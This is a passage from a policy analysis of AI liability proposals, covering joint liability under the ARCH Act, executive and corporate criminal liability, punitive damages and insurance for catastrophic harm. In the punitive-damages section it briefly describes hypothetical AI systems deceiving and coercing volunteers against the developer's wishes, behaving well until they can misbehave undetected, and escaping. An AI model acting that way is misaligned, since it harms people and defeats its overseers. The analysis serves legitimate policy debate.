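The ARCH Act would create such an exception for catastrophes, covering every frontier developer in the "chain of development". The chain includes the developer of a base model, any developer that significantly improved the model's abilities, and any developer that released the weights that made the harmful use possible. A base-model developer stays in the chain even if another company used distillation (training a new model on an existing model's outputs).

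The Future of Life Institute lists three factors for dividing damages among developers. The court would consider how much each developer's work on the model's capabilities caused the harm, how much the developer shaped the way the model was running at the time, and how close the developer's actions were to the harm in time and function. The factors don't include how careful each developer was. If one developer, Ash, trained the model to refuse dangerous commands and another, Birch, removed the refusals, Birch's share would rise because its change led more directly to the accident. But if Ash and Birch contributed equally and only Ash tested its work, they would pay equally.

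The Act doesn't specify who bears an insolvent developer's share, though one more sentence in the bill could settle this. It allows contribution "based on proportionate causal contribution", which can be read two ways in the power grid case. If Birch owes 30% of the total, Cedar recovers $900 million after paying the victims and bears $2.1 billion. If Birch owes three-quarters of whatever the solvent developers must cover, Cedar bears $750 million, which is $1.35 billion less.

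Only companies that meet the Act's definition of a frontier developer can be in the chain. If Cedar had never carried out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, it would owe nothing under the Act, and Birch would owe the full $3 billion despite its 30% share. The Act also exempts deployers, companies that build the model into their products, resellers, cloud providers and ordinary users, unless they share day-to-day management with a developer in the chain. That condition stops a developer from escaping liability by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary that it still runs.

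In the chemical plant case, the residents could collect all of their damages from the developer, even though the court assigned half of the responsibility to the software company and the plant together. Both companies would still face claims under existing law. But the Act gives the developer a right of contribution only against other frontier developers, so it would have to rely on the state's general law to recover anything from the software company or the plant. This comes close to placing all liability on the developer.

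### Contracts that pass the cost on

A developer could try to avoid this result by putting an indemnity clause in the contract that sells the software company access to its model. The clause would require the company to reimburse the developer for everything the developer has to pay. The Future of Life Institute says developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to companies that have little ability to test the model. The ARCH Act would void any such clause that required anyone other than a frontier developer to cover a frontier developer's liability under the Act.

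Arnold had recommended a limit of this kind that would leave developers free to indemnify their users. The ARCH Act allows this because its ban applies only to promises that protect a frontier developer. It also allows frontier developers to indemnify each other, so Ash could make Cedar promise to cover Ash's share. The ban binds only the courts of the state that adopts it, so a developer might get another state's courts to enforce a banned clause.

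The wording may also unintentionally void a developer's liability insurance for the catastrophes the Act covers, because an insurer is a person other than a frontier developer and promises by contract to defend and indemnify its customer. A court would probably look for a way around this literal reading, but a state could easily remove the doubt by exempting insurance.

### Five years of liability for released weights

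The ARCH Act's five-year rule for published weights also covers models that other people derive from those weights. If Birch publishes weights in January 2028 and somebody uses a modified copy to attack a water system in 2031, Birch can owe the full loss, as long as the attack was reasonably foreseeable. An attack in March 2033 would fall outside the five years.

It is unclear whether this special rule limits Birch's liability or adds to it. The Act's general rule makes a frontier developer liable for all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes, with no foreseeability test and no five-year limit. If the general rule also covers models with published weights, the special rule adds little. If the special rule replaces the general rule for those models, the Act treats a developer that publishes its weights more leniently than one that keeps the model on its own servers, where it can monitor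 users and shut the model down. Ramakrishnan worries about developers' incentive to publish, and this reading would strengthen it.

In practice, joint liability burdens open release more than hosted access. A company that hosts its model can vet business customers, charge them for the risk and cut them off. A company that publishes weights usually can't do any of this, and it can't recover a share of the damages from an anonymous person who removed the safeguards. Arnold, who calls open release a major source of innovation, suggested limiting strict liability to the largest developers or letting developers apply for a safe harbour. The ARCH Act adopts the size limit but has no safe harbour, so a developer that studied the risks carefully before publishing would have the same liability as one that didn't.

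### Sharing liability across the value chain

The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, spreads liability much more widely, across a "value chain" that includes distributors and deployers as well as frontier developers. These parties are jointly and severally liable if a court finds that the model was defective and that their own acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the harm (one close enough for the law to count).

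The software company in the plant case would be exempt under the ARCH Act, but under the companion bill it could owe the full $3 billion. The residents would probably pursue the developer first because it has more money. The software company would face a serious risk of having to pay if the developer were bankrupt or could prove that it was no longer the manufacturer. The developer would have difficulty proving this, because neither routine fine-tuning nor any change it should have expected counts as a substantial alteration.

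The factors for dividing damages also differ from the ARCH Act's. A court would consider whose decisions contributed to the defect and who had access to information about the model's risks. Both factors would usually increase the developer's share. The ban on indemnity is also better drafted. It applies to indemnity promises by companies in the value chain, so it does not affect insurers, and it stops frontier developers from shifting liability to each other.

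The Future of Life Institute's summary for legislators describes the companion bill inconsistently. It says that "Liability only falls on frontier AI developers" and not on startups, but also that distributors and deployers can be jointly and severally liable. The bill's text supports the second statement. However, the bill makes each company jointly liable only "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause. A defendant could argue that this phrase limits its liability to its own share, which would defeat the purpose of joint liability.

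### Compensation and fairness

The main argument for joint liability is that victims get paid. *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability* explains that when each defendant owes only its own share, the victim has to find and collect from everyone responsible, "hoping (often vainly)" to recover the full loss. Joint liability shifts that work to the companies, which know much more about who changed the model and how. Victims must still show that each company they sue contributed to the harm, but they don't have to show how much each one contributed before they can collect.

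ATRA objects that a company with minimal responsibility may have to pay the entire judgment. *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, a guide to the rule by the law firm Kennedys, says many defendants don't expect this. If Cedar's share of responsibility were 1%, its part of the loss would be $30 million, but it could have to pay the full $3 billion.

However, Cedar's percentage only compares its responsibility with that of the others, and doesn't measure how much of the harm it caused. If the grid would have stayed up without Cedar's work, Cedar was a cause of the whole $3 billion loss. Somebody has to bear Ash's unpaid share, and Cedar has a stronger connection to the accident than the victims do. This argument is most persuasive if Cedar was careless. Under strict liability, Cedar may have done nothing wrong, so the argument has to rest on its choice to take part in a dangerous and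 profitable activity.

Joint liability also makes lawsuits more valuable. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) gives the example of a $100 claim against two equally responsible defendants, where the victim has a 50% chance of winning against each. If each defendant owes only half, the claim is worth $50 on average. Under joint liability, the victim can collect the full $100 by winning against either defendant. If the two results are independent, the chance of that is 75%, and the claim is worth $75. That gives lawyers a stronger reason to sue and, in this example, makes settlement harder. But if the victim would either win against both defendants or lose against both, joint liability can encourage settlement when litigation is cheap. Claims under the ARCH Act would often fit this second case, because every defendant's liability would depend on whether the same model caused the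 catastrophe.

### Whether developers would check their partners

Supporters also expect joint liability to make developers supervise each other. According to *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, economists generally favour it where one party can monitor and control the others, as a main contractor can with its subcontractors, but may prefer separate shares of liability where the parties act independently. A developer resembles the main contractor if it hosts its model and approves each business customer, but not if it published the model's weights two years ago.

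Even a hosting developer may check a partner's finances more closely than its safety testing. Kornhauser and Revesz show that under strict liability, joint liability and separate shares deter equally well if every defendant can pay, because a defendant that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others through contribution. Birch therefore has little to fear from a careless partner with plenty of money, but more to fear from one that may go bankrupt.

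If one partner is already insolvent, joint liability can make the other either more or less careful. Leaving Cedar aside, suppose there is a 1% chance of the accident and a better shutdown system would reduce the loss from $3 billion to $2.2 billion. The system would prevent $8 million of expected harm. If it costs $5 million and Birch owes only 30% of the loss, Birch won't buy it, because it would save only $2.4 million in expected liability. If Birch is jointly liable and could pay the whole loss, it would save the full $8 million, so it would buy the system.

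But suppose Birch has only $2 billion and the system costs $2 million. With separate shares, Birch buys it to save $2.4 million. Under joint liability, the accident would bankrupt Birch with or without the system, so the system saves Birch nothing and Birch doesn't buy it. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, in which one company's insolvency leads another to act as if it were insolvent too. Birch would still want to make the accident less likely, since it would lose its $2 billion, but would have no financial reason to make the accident smaller.

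### What happened after states limited the rule

Most of the evidence suggests that accidents decreased in states that limited joint liability, whereas they should have increased if joint liability makes companies more careful. Carvell and colleagues used death certificates from 1981 to 2004 to compare states before and after reform, adjusting for each state's own trend. They excluded car accidents, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. Limiting the rule was associated with a 2.8% decrease in the remaining accidental deaths, or about 1,400 fewer deaths a year if every state had done it.

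Several checks support a causal interpretation. The reforms had no clear effect on deaths from car accidents or overdoses, deaths didn't start to fall in the two years before a reform, and the estimated effect was larger for reforms that had been in place longer. Carvell and colleagues suggest that when a rich defendant owes only its own share, it has a reason to prove that others were responsible too. Even people with no money then face the cost and trouble of a lawsuit, so they take more care.

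But an earlier study, *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007), found no significant effect from limiting the rule. It counted overdoses, which were rising quickly, and its main analysis didn't allow for separate state trends. Adding those trends changed the estimate from a small increase in deaths to a small decrease, but neither was statistically significant. The finding of fewer deaths therefore depends heavily on reasonable choices about which deaths to count and whether to allow for state trends.

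Studies of other harms mostly agree with the later one. Currie and Macleod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, found that limiting joint liability reduced complications of labour in American births from 1989 to 2001. They also worked on the accidental death study, so the results aren't fully independent. Marchand (2016), in *Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes?*, found that companies released less hazardous waste after states limited joint liability. Pollution is more like AI accidents than childbirth is, but Marchand's paper is a graduate policy essay and weaker evidence than the larger studies.

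These findings are a good reason to doubt that joint liability always increases care, but they are weaker evidence about the ARCH Act. The fall in accidental deaths was concentrated among young children and people over 65, and falls were the most common type of accident in the data, so much of the change may have come from people such as landlords. The suggested explanation also depends on rich defendants bringing poorer ones into court. The ARCH Act's chain contains only frontier developers, most of which are rich, and existing law would still govern claims against everyone else.

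The effect of each liability rule also depends on how the safeguards work together. A power grid might be safe if either Ash's refusal training or Cedar's monitoring worked properly, so each company can be tempted to rely on the other. Carvell and colleagues' model assumes a negligence rule and courts that can't observe care perfectly. In that model, separate shares make both companies too careless here, while joint liability makes the richer one too careful and the other too careless. The ideal rule would charge each company for the harm it could have prevented on its own, so each would owe the full $3 billion. Neither rule does that, because the victims can't recover more than they lost.

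## Personal liability of executives and directors

Joint liability divides a loss among companies, but individuals decide when a model is ready. Suppose that in the chemical plant case, the developer's chief executive had read a test report showing that users could get around the model's refusals by splitting up a task, and released the model anyway to meet a deadline. If the residents win, her company pays. Under personal liability, she would also have to pay with her own money or serve time in prison.

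### Why suing the company may not deter its executives

Shareholders and executives normally don't have to pay a company's debts. But injured people can generally sue an officer who personally took part in a tort, even if she was acting for the company. The residents might therefore already have a negligence claim against the chief executive, though she probably wouldn't pay the damages herself.

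Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, lets a company reimburse an officer's legal costs, settlements and damages if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving its interests. The company can also buy directors' and officers' insurance. These policies usually exclude deliberate crime and fraud, but often only after a final judgment, so a settlement avoids the exclusion. In 2006 the legal scholars Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements with their own money. Insurance might protect executives and directors less after an AI catastrophe, because these policies commonly exclude claims for bodily injury and property damage.

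An executive's incentives can also differ from her company's. Suppose an early launch would earn the developer an extra $300 million but create a 1% chance of an accident causing $40 billion in damages, which the company could pay. The expected liability is $400 million, so the shareholders would be better off waiting. But the chief executive gets a $20 million bonus for launching this year, and she would lose $500 million in shares and future pay if the accident happened. Her expected loss is $5 million, so launching early leaves her $15 million better off on average.

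Removing that gain with damages alone would be hard. The accident happens only one time in a hundred, so a court would have to take another $1.5 billion from her after an accident, which is probably more than she owns. A penalty for breaking a safety rule can be much smaller because it doesn't depend on an accident. If regulators catch a skipped test three times in ten, a $50 million penalty is enough. Prison can deter people who couldn't pay either sum, and a company or insurer can't serve the sentence for them.

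A personal penalty is less necessary for a founder who owns a tenth of the shares and has no bonus at stake. She would lose $10 million on average by launching early, so her company's liability already gives her a reason to wait. This no longer holds if an accident could cost more than the company can pay, because she would then share in the whole gain from launching early but only part of the loss.

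### What the proposals would punish

Aguirre's *Appendixes* would make a company strictly liable for a top-tier system, but its executives and board members personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The worst cases would bring criminal penalties. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from reasonable care, so victims would have to prove more against an executive than in an ordinary negligence suit. A chief executive who ignored a test report of a weakness in the model might be liable. She wouldn't be liable if her staff had tested the model competently and missed the weakness, although her company would still owe the full damages.

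The safe harbours restore the liability "to which people and companies would normally be subject", so they probably protect executives as well. Appendix C doesn't stop a company from reimbursing its executives. Delaware courts distinguish gross negligence from bad faith, so a company could often reimburse a grossly negligent executive who thought she was acting in its interests.

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, the Responsible Advanced AI Act, would punish people for breaking its permit rules, whether or not anybody got hurt. According to thezvi, a person would commit a felony, with a sentence of 10 to 25 years, by:

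- ignoring an emergency order and failing to take steps within their power to comply
- training a system after the agency had rejected the permit application
- knowingly breaking the conditions of a permit
- knowingly making a false statement in an application
- fraudulently claiming that they intended to take safety precautions.

Lesser offences would carry six months to a year in prison, plus fines. They include using or improving a frontier model without a permit, knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application, and deliberately lowering a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny. Recklessness that leads to a breach of the requirements would also be an offence.

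These penalties give a developer a reason not to apply. The people responsible face at least 10 years in prison if the developer trains a system after its application is rejected, but they seem to face at most one year if it never applies. thezvi criticises this gap and would also make sabotaging a benchmark a felony. He thinks the long sentences are probably acceptable because prosecutors would have to prove that people knowingly broke the rules or openly defied them. He is less comfortable with sending an engineer to prison for a decade and hopes prosecutors would pursue more senior people instead.

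The Center for AI Policy mentioned no criminal penalties when it announced the 2025 successor bill, but a bill now in Congress includes them. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violates the order, or wilfully directs or induces someone else to, could get up to 10 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. Prosecutors could therefore charge a chief executive who told her staff to keep training the model despite the order.

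This offence would be easier to prove than most, because the government must serve the developer with an order that describes the restrictions. However, an executive who thinks an order is wrong would have to obey it before she could challenge it in court. A provisional order can last about 45 days, and courts can hear only constitutional claims against it until the Secretary issues a final order.

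The bill sorts developers into three tiers based on training computation, revenue and spending on AI (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A developer's tier determines which reporting and audit duties apply, but the criminal penalty for defying an order is the same in every tier.

### Would the ARCH Act make a founder strictly liable?

The ARCH Act may impose the harshest personal liability of all, though it has no criminal offences. Its definition of a frontier developer includes any "person" who controls such a developer by managing day to day how it builds, tests or releases its models. It excludes passive investors and board members who don't manage that work. A founder who runs the company and approves its releases seems to meet the definition. If so, the residents in the plant case could demand the full $3 billion from her, however careful she had been.

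The Act doesn't define "person", but state codes usually define the word to include individuals unless a statute indicates otherwise. The Future of Life Institute defines it that way in the companion product liability bill. The exclusion for an "individual member of a governing body" would also be unnecessary if the definition covered only companies. The Superfund law, which expressly covers individuals, provides a precedent. In *New York v. Shore Realty* (1985), a federal appeals court held an officer who ran a contaminated site personally liable under that law as the site's operator.

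The best argument for limiting the definition to companies is that, read literally, it covers too many people. It includes any person whom a developer *controls* through day-to-day managerial authority over AI development, which describes every engineer on the project. A legislature is unlikely to want a junior engineer who did nothing wrong to owe $3 billion. A judge could avoid that result by deciding that the whole passage concerns parent companies and subsidiaries, as this kind of wording often does. A judge could also exclude the engineers but still cover the founder. The text somewhat favours covering her, but a state that adopts the Act should say expressly whether it does.

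If the Act does cover founders, it would sometimes hold the wrong person liable. A founder who insisted on excellent testing could have to pay for the whole loss, while an outside director who knew about a failed test and voted for release would owe nothing under the Act, because voting at a board meeting isn't day-to-day management. Existing law would still apply to the director. A wealthy founder could also protect her fortune by handing daily control to a hired executive with much less money.

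The Future of Life Institute's ban on indemnity clauses would affect her differently under each bill. Under the ARCH Act, her company could still reimburse her because it is a frontier developer, but the wording that might void the company's insurance might also void her directors' insurance. She would then have no protection if the company went bankrupt. The companion bill would void her company's promise to reimburse her but leave her insurance in place.

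### How existing laws hold executives responsible

Shareholders can already sue directors on a company's behalf for failing to oversee its main risks. Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026) explains that under Delaware law the shareholders must show that the board either had no reporting system at all or consciously ignored the one it had. SolarWinds, a software company that suffered a major hack, had made two board committees responsible for cybersecurity. Neither committee reported to the full board before the attack, but a court still dismissed the suit in 2022. In 2025 the same court allowed a claim against the directors of a drug company that had no committee overseeing regulatory compliance and no process for showing the directors official warning letters. An AI developer's board can therefore protect itself fairly easily by setting up a safety committee. Any damages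 would go to the company, not to the people its model injured.

Other laws impose duties on executives more directly. The table describes four of them.

| Law | Who is responsible | What the authorities must prove | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US responsible corporate officer doctrine, in food and drug law | Officers with authority over the problem | A violation that the officer could have prevented or corrected | Usually a year in prison for a first offence |
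| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies | The officer knowingly certified a false or non-compliant financial report | 10 years in prison, or 20 if wilful |
| UK senior managers regime in finance | Managers with assigned responsibilities | The manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach | Unlimited fine and a ban |
| UK Online Safety Act, 2023 | Managers whom a company names to the regulator | The manager failed to take all reasonable steps to stop certain information offences | Two years in prison for the most serious offences |

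The American officer doctrine comes closest to strict liability. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. He was convicted and fined $250, although he had assigned the problem to subordinates. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975) because he had the authority to correct the problem. A defendant can avoid conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

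Prosecutors seldom use the doctrine, but the penalties have sometimes been much heavier. Three executives of the company that sold OxyContin pleaded guilty in 2007 and paid $34.5 million in total. Two executives of an egg producer each received three months in jail after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, although prosecutors didn't have to prove that the executives knew the eggs were contaminated. There is little evidence on whether the threat of prosecution has made food or drugs safer. To use the doctrine for AI, a legislature would first have to create a suitable offence, such as releasing a frontier model without a required test.

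Sarbanes-Oxley allows long prison sentences, but prosecutors must prove that the executive acted knowingly. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the Act, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to the accounting fraud. The accounting researchers Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that companies manipulated their accounts less after the Act but made more changes to the business itself, such as cutting research spending, to reach profit targets. The study can't separate the effect of executive certification from the effects of the rest of the Act or the scandals that led to it, but it suggests that executives may change how they reach a target when one method becomes riskier.

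Britain's finance regime was originally going to require senior managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016, before regulators had used it, and regulators have fined few senior managers since. The case closest to AI involved Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB, which moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and locked many of them out of their accounts. A regulator fined him £81,620 in 2023 because he hadn't properly checked that the main supplier was ready. Regulators fined the bank itself a total of £48.65 million. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, most firms said the regime had improved behaviour, but they had an incentive to tell their regulator that. A separate crime of recklessly causing a bank to fail, which carries up to seven years in prison, has apparently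 never led to a conviction.

The Online Safety Act is too recent to assess fairly. Under the Act, managers can be prosecuted over information that their company withholds from the regulator, Ofcom, or falsifies. Officers can also be prosecuted if the company defies certain orders to protect children with their consent or through their neglect. Early penalties went to companies. In October 2025, for example, Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring information requests.

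These laws suggest that a legislature will struggle to make an offence both easy to prove and severely punished. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. An offence with a 10-year sentence will usually require proof of knowledge, which makes it harder to convict executives who deliberately stay uninformed.

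### Objections to personal liability

Prosecutors may punish whoever is easiest to blame. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds over its statements about security, the only individual it named was the company's security chief. According to Frantz Ward, he was the first security chief the agency had sued, and it dropped the case in November 2025. The British finance regime reduces this risk by making firms record in advance which senior manager is responsible for what. An AI law could require each developer to name the executive who approves releases. That executive would also need real authority to refuse a release, or the company could name someone to take the blame for releases they couldn't stop.

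Personal liability may also cause skilled people to leave. In 2021 a Chinese court held five independent directors of Kangmei Pharmaceutical each liable for up to 10% of about 2.5 billion yuan in losses from false accounts, and dozens of independent directors at other companies resigned in the following weeks. Those who resigned faced very large liability for a small salary and had little control over the accounts. A founder with billions of dollars in shares has much more reason to stay. The risk of departures is therefore a stronger objection to the ARCH Act's possible liability for engineers than to Aguirre's rule, which requires gross negligence.

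As proposed, California's Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (Wiener, Roth and Stern, 2024), would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance* warned that developers might fear up to four years in jail for honest mistakes. An honest mistake isn't perjury, which requires a statement the speaker knows is false, but an executive might still worry that a prosecutor wouldn't believe her. Legislators removed the perjury penalty in August 2024, and the governor vetoed the bill the next month.

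The most serious objection to personal liability for frontier AI is that it encourages concealment, when other developers need to learn from accidents and near misses. An executive who could go to prison may prefer not to have test results in writing. She can also refuse to answer investigators' questions that might incriminate her, a right her company doesn't have. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by punishing a cover-up more severely than the accident itself. Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, was convicted in 2022 of hiding a data breach from federal investigators and received probation. The 2024 AI bill would also protect whistleblowers. Neither measure helps if a company avoids running the test, so personal penalties work better alongside mandatory testing.

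Intent is often hard to prove in a large company. Most crimes require both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, according to Just Security. In the plant case, the chief executive who read the test report could say she thought the later fixes had worked. If five managers each knew part of the problem, prosecutors might be unable to convict any of them.

### Prosecuting the company instead

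Slabe proposes a new corporate offence that would not require prosecutors to identify one guilty person. They would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence could cover incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion if the harm was large enough. The company would avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. The offence is similar to a presumption of negligence, but it leads to a criminal conviction instead of damages.

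Slabe modelled the proposal on a British offence of failing to prevent fraud. He prefers his approach to one suggested by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat an AI system's conduct as a company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from it. Slabe objects that under Diamantis's approach, a company's precautions wouldn't affect its guilt, and prosecutors would still have to establish a state of mind, perhaps from a pattern of harmful behaviour.

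Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed a different corporate crime in September 2026. Nair (2026) reports that it would cover companies with practical control over an AI system's design, training, deployment or safety settings when the system takes part in a crime. Penalties would include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and possibly a suspension of operations. According to Forkast, the proposal has no safe harbour and would apply to past incidents. The US Constitution forbids states from punishing conduct that wasn't a crime when it happened, so the retroactive part is unlikely to survive unless existing law already covered that conduct.

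Slabe notes that a court could order a convicted company to withdraw a model or rebuild its safety programme under supervision, which an award of damages can't do. He expects few convictions but thinks the threat would change how companies behave. However, the shareholders would pay any fine, and the chief executive who launched early might keep her $20 million bonus. Slabe argues that a conviction also damages officers' careers and reputations, but that may not worry an executive who has already left. A legislature could add a separate offence for officers. The British fraud offence doesn't include one, but the Australian workplace manslaughter laws that Slabe worked on do. When negligence causes a death at work, those laws allow fines in the tens of millions for the employer and up to 25 years in prison for its officers.

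## Harms larger than a company can pay

Punishing executives doesn't compensate victims. No executive could pay for a catastrophe, and often the company couldn't either. A company that can't pay the damages it owes is called judgment-proof. It goes bankrupt, and its victims bear the rest of the loss. The problem is worst in the top tier, because legislatures put models there for their ability to cause enormous harm.

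### How limited assets weaken liability

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer has only $50 billion to lose, an accident that costs $50 billion would ruin it just as a $1 trillion accident would. The developer therefore expects to pay 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million, which is 5% of the expected harm.

The standard analysis is Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let x be the cost of a developer's care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, L the harm and y the developer's assets. Society does best when this sum is as small as possible:

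x + p(x) × L

If the harm exceeds its assets, a strictly liable developer minimises a different sum:

x + p(x) × y

Because the developer can pay only y, which is less than the harm L, it takes too little care and starts too many risky projects. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

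He also found that limited assets weaken strict liability more than negligence. Suppose a precaution costs $40 million and would halve the 0.1% chance of disaster. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so the developer should take it. The table shows what the developer expects to spend, assuming victims can always prove a lapse.

| Developer's choice | Strict liability | Negligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
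| Takes the precaution | $40 million + $25 million = $65 million | $40 million |
| Skips the precaution | $50 million | $50 million |

The developer saves $15 million by skipping the precaution under strict liability, but saves $10 million by taking it under negligence, because a careful developer then owes nothing. Moving a model into a top tier with strict liability could therefore make its developer less careful. This depends on victims being able to prove that the developer skipped the precaution. If they could prove it less than 80% of the time, the developer would skip the precaution under negligence too. Below 50%, negligence would give the developer less reason to take care than strict liability does.

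Strict liability also loses some of its main advantage, which is that it discourages releases whose remaining risk outweighs their value. After the precaution, the model still carries $500 million of expected harm, but the developer expects to pay only $25 million of it. If the release would earn $100 million, the developer releases the model under either rule.

### Market value and money for victims

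Even if investors valued a leading developer at $1.75 trillion, which is more than the harm in the example, victims couldn't collect that sum.

A company's market value is what investors will pay for a share of its future profits. That value belongs to the shareholders. Victims can claim only what the company owns, such as cash, equipment and its models. The company could raise more by selling new shares, but only at the price investors would pay after the accident.

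BP paid more than $65 billion over time for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, partly by selling assets and partly from later earnings. The spill didn't reduce the value of its other oil fields. But an AI developer's most valuable asset may be the model that caused the disaster, and a government might forbid anyone to run it. Developers also rent many of their chips from cloud companies, and victims can't claim rented chips. In an American bankruptcy, tort victims come after secured lenders and share what is left with the other ordinary creditors, as Hansmann and Kraakman explain in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*. A developer that borrows heavily against its assets leaves less for victims.

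A developer's market value matters more for deterrence than for compensation. Suppose an accident would wipe out 80% of a $1.75 trillion developer's value through lost customers and government orders, and damages would take the remaining $350 billion. If the chance of the accident is 0.1%, the shareholders' expected loss is $1.75 billion. That exceeds the $1 billion of expected harm to others, so they have good reason to avoid the accident even though most of its victims would go unpaid. Only a fifth of the shareholders' expected loss comes from liability. The developer with $50 billion to lose better represents a smaller rival, whose shareholders have far less at stake.

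Even the richest developer could cause harm that exceeds the company's total value. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A 0.1% chance of an engineered pandemic on that scale is an expected loss of $16 billion. That is about nine times the expected loss to the richest developer's shareholders, who can lose no more than the company is worth.

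After some disasters, no court would be left to award damages. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, and each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, the expected harm would be $80 billion, but the expected damages would be zero however rich the developer was. The developer's executives would also die, so they already have a reason to avoid the accident, and liability doesn't strengthen it.

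### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues for strict liability because some risk remains even when developers take care. For harms too large for anyone to compensate or insure, he would let courts award punitive damages in smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a much larger one. The developer would then pay in advance for a catastrophe that could bankrupt it or leave no courts to hold it liable.

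Weil describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the system pursued its goal against its developer's wishes, and a more capable system with the same fault might cause harm on a scale that no court could deal with. Under Weil's proposal, the developer would also pay for having risked that larger harm.

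The size of the award depends on how often such warnings occur. In the trillion-dollar example, the developer expects to pay $50 million of the $1 billion risk, which leaves $950 million. Suppose the same fault has a 2% chance of first causing a smaller accident with $100 million of harm. To make the developer face the whole risk, the court would have to add:

$950 million ÷ 0.02 = $47.5 billion

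The developer could barely pay this. If the chance of a warning were 10%, $9.5 billion would be enough. If it were 1%, the award would have to be $95 billion, which the developer doesn't have, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

American constitutional law is an obstacle to punitive damages this large. An award of $47.5 billion would be 475 times the victims' loss, and the Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be lawful. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), however, it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. That reasoning supports Weil's proposal, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people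 who aren't part of the case, and Weil would be asking courts to charge a developer for a danger to almost everyone.

The Hugging Face intrusion is the kind of near miss he has in mind. If Hugging Face's provable losses were $5 million, a single-digit ratio would limit punitive damages to less than $50 million. That would be a small sum for OpenAI and would not reflect the danger of a more capable model escaping.

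The incentive itself is also flawed, because a developer can reduce its punitive damages by preventing small, visible accidents without fixing their cause. In the clinical trial, it could add a filter that blocks coercive emails but leave the system's tendency to coerce people unchanged. That would reduce the chance of a warning but not of a catastrophe. Some faults may produce no warnings at all, for example if a model behaves well until it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly. Punitive damages work best where the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent large ones.

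### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would make a developer pay for risk each year, whether or not an accident happens. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would create an agency that could require developers to carry insurance. Few developers would buy enough voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses that victims would otherwise bear if the developer went bankrupt.

Suppose the developer with $50 billion to lose had to buy $200 billion of cover. At a 0.1% chance of the trillion-dollar accident, the premium would be at least $200 million, four times what the developer would expect to pay without insurance. If the insurer could confirm that the $40 million precaution had halved the risk, it could cut the premium by $100 million. The developer would then take the precaution it had skipped under strict liability alone.

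If an insurer can't tell how careful a developer is, it can't lower the premium when the developer takes more care, so insurance can make developers less careful. Shavell illustrates this with a utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. Without the policy, the utility might pay for better staff training because it would have $200 million at risk. Once insured, it might skip the training if the insurer wouldn't notice. In the AI example, this matters most for medium-sized catastrophes. A $100 billion accident would ruin the developer if it were uninsured but cost it nothing if it were insured, while a $1 trillion accident would ruin it either way.

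*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares mandatory insurance with a rule that only companies with enough assets may engage in a risky activity. An asset requirement doesn't weaken qualifying companies' incentives to be careful, so it can be the better rule if insurers can't observe how careful a company is. But it keeps out small companies whose work is worth the risk. For example, a chemical plant might have expected losses of only $100,000 but need $2 million in assets because its worst accident could cost that much. For frontier AI, an asset requirement would exclude new competitors and do little about the largest harms, which exceed every developer's assets.

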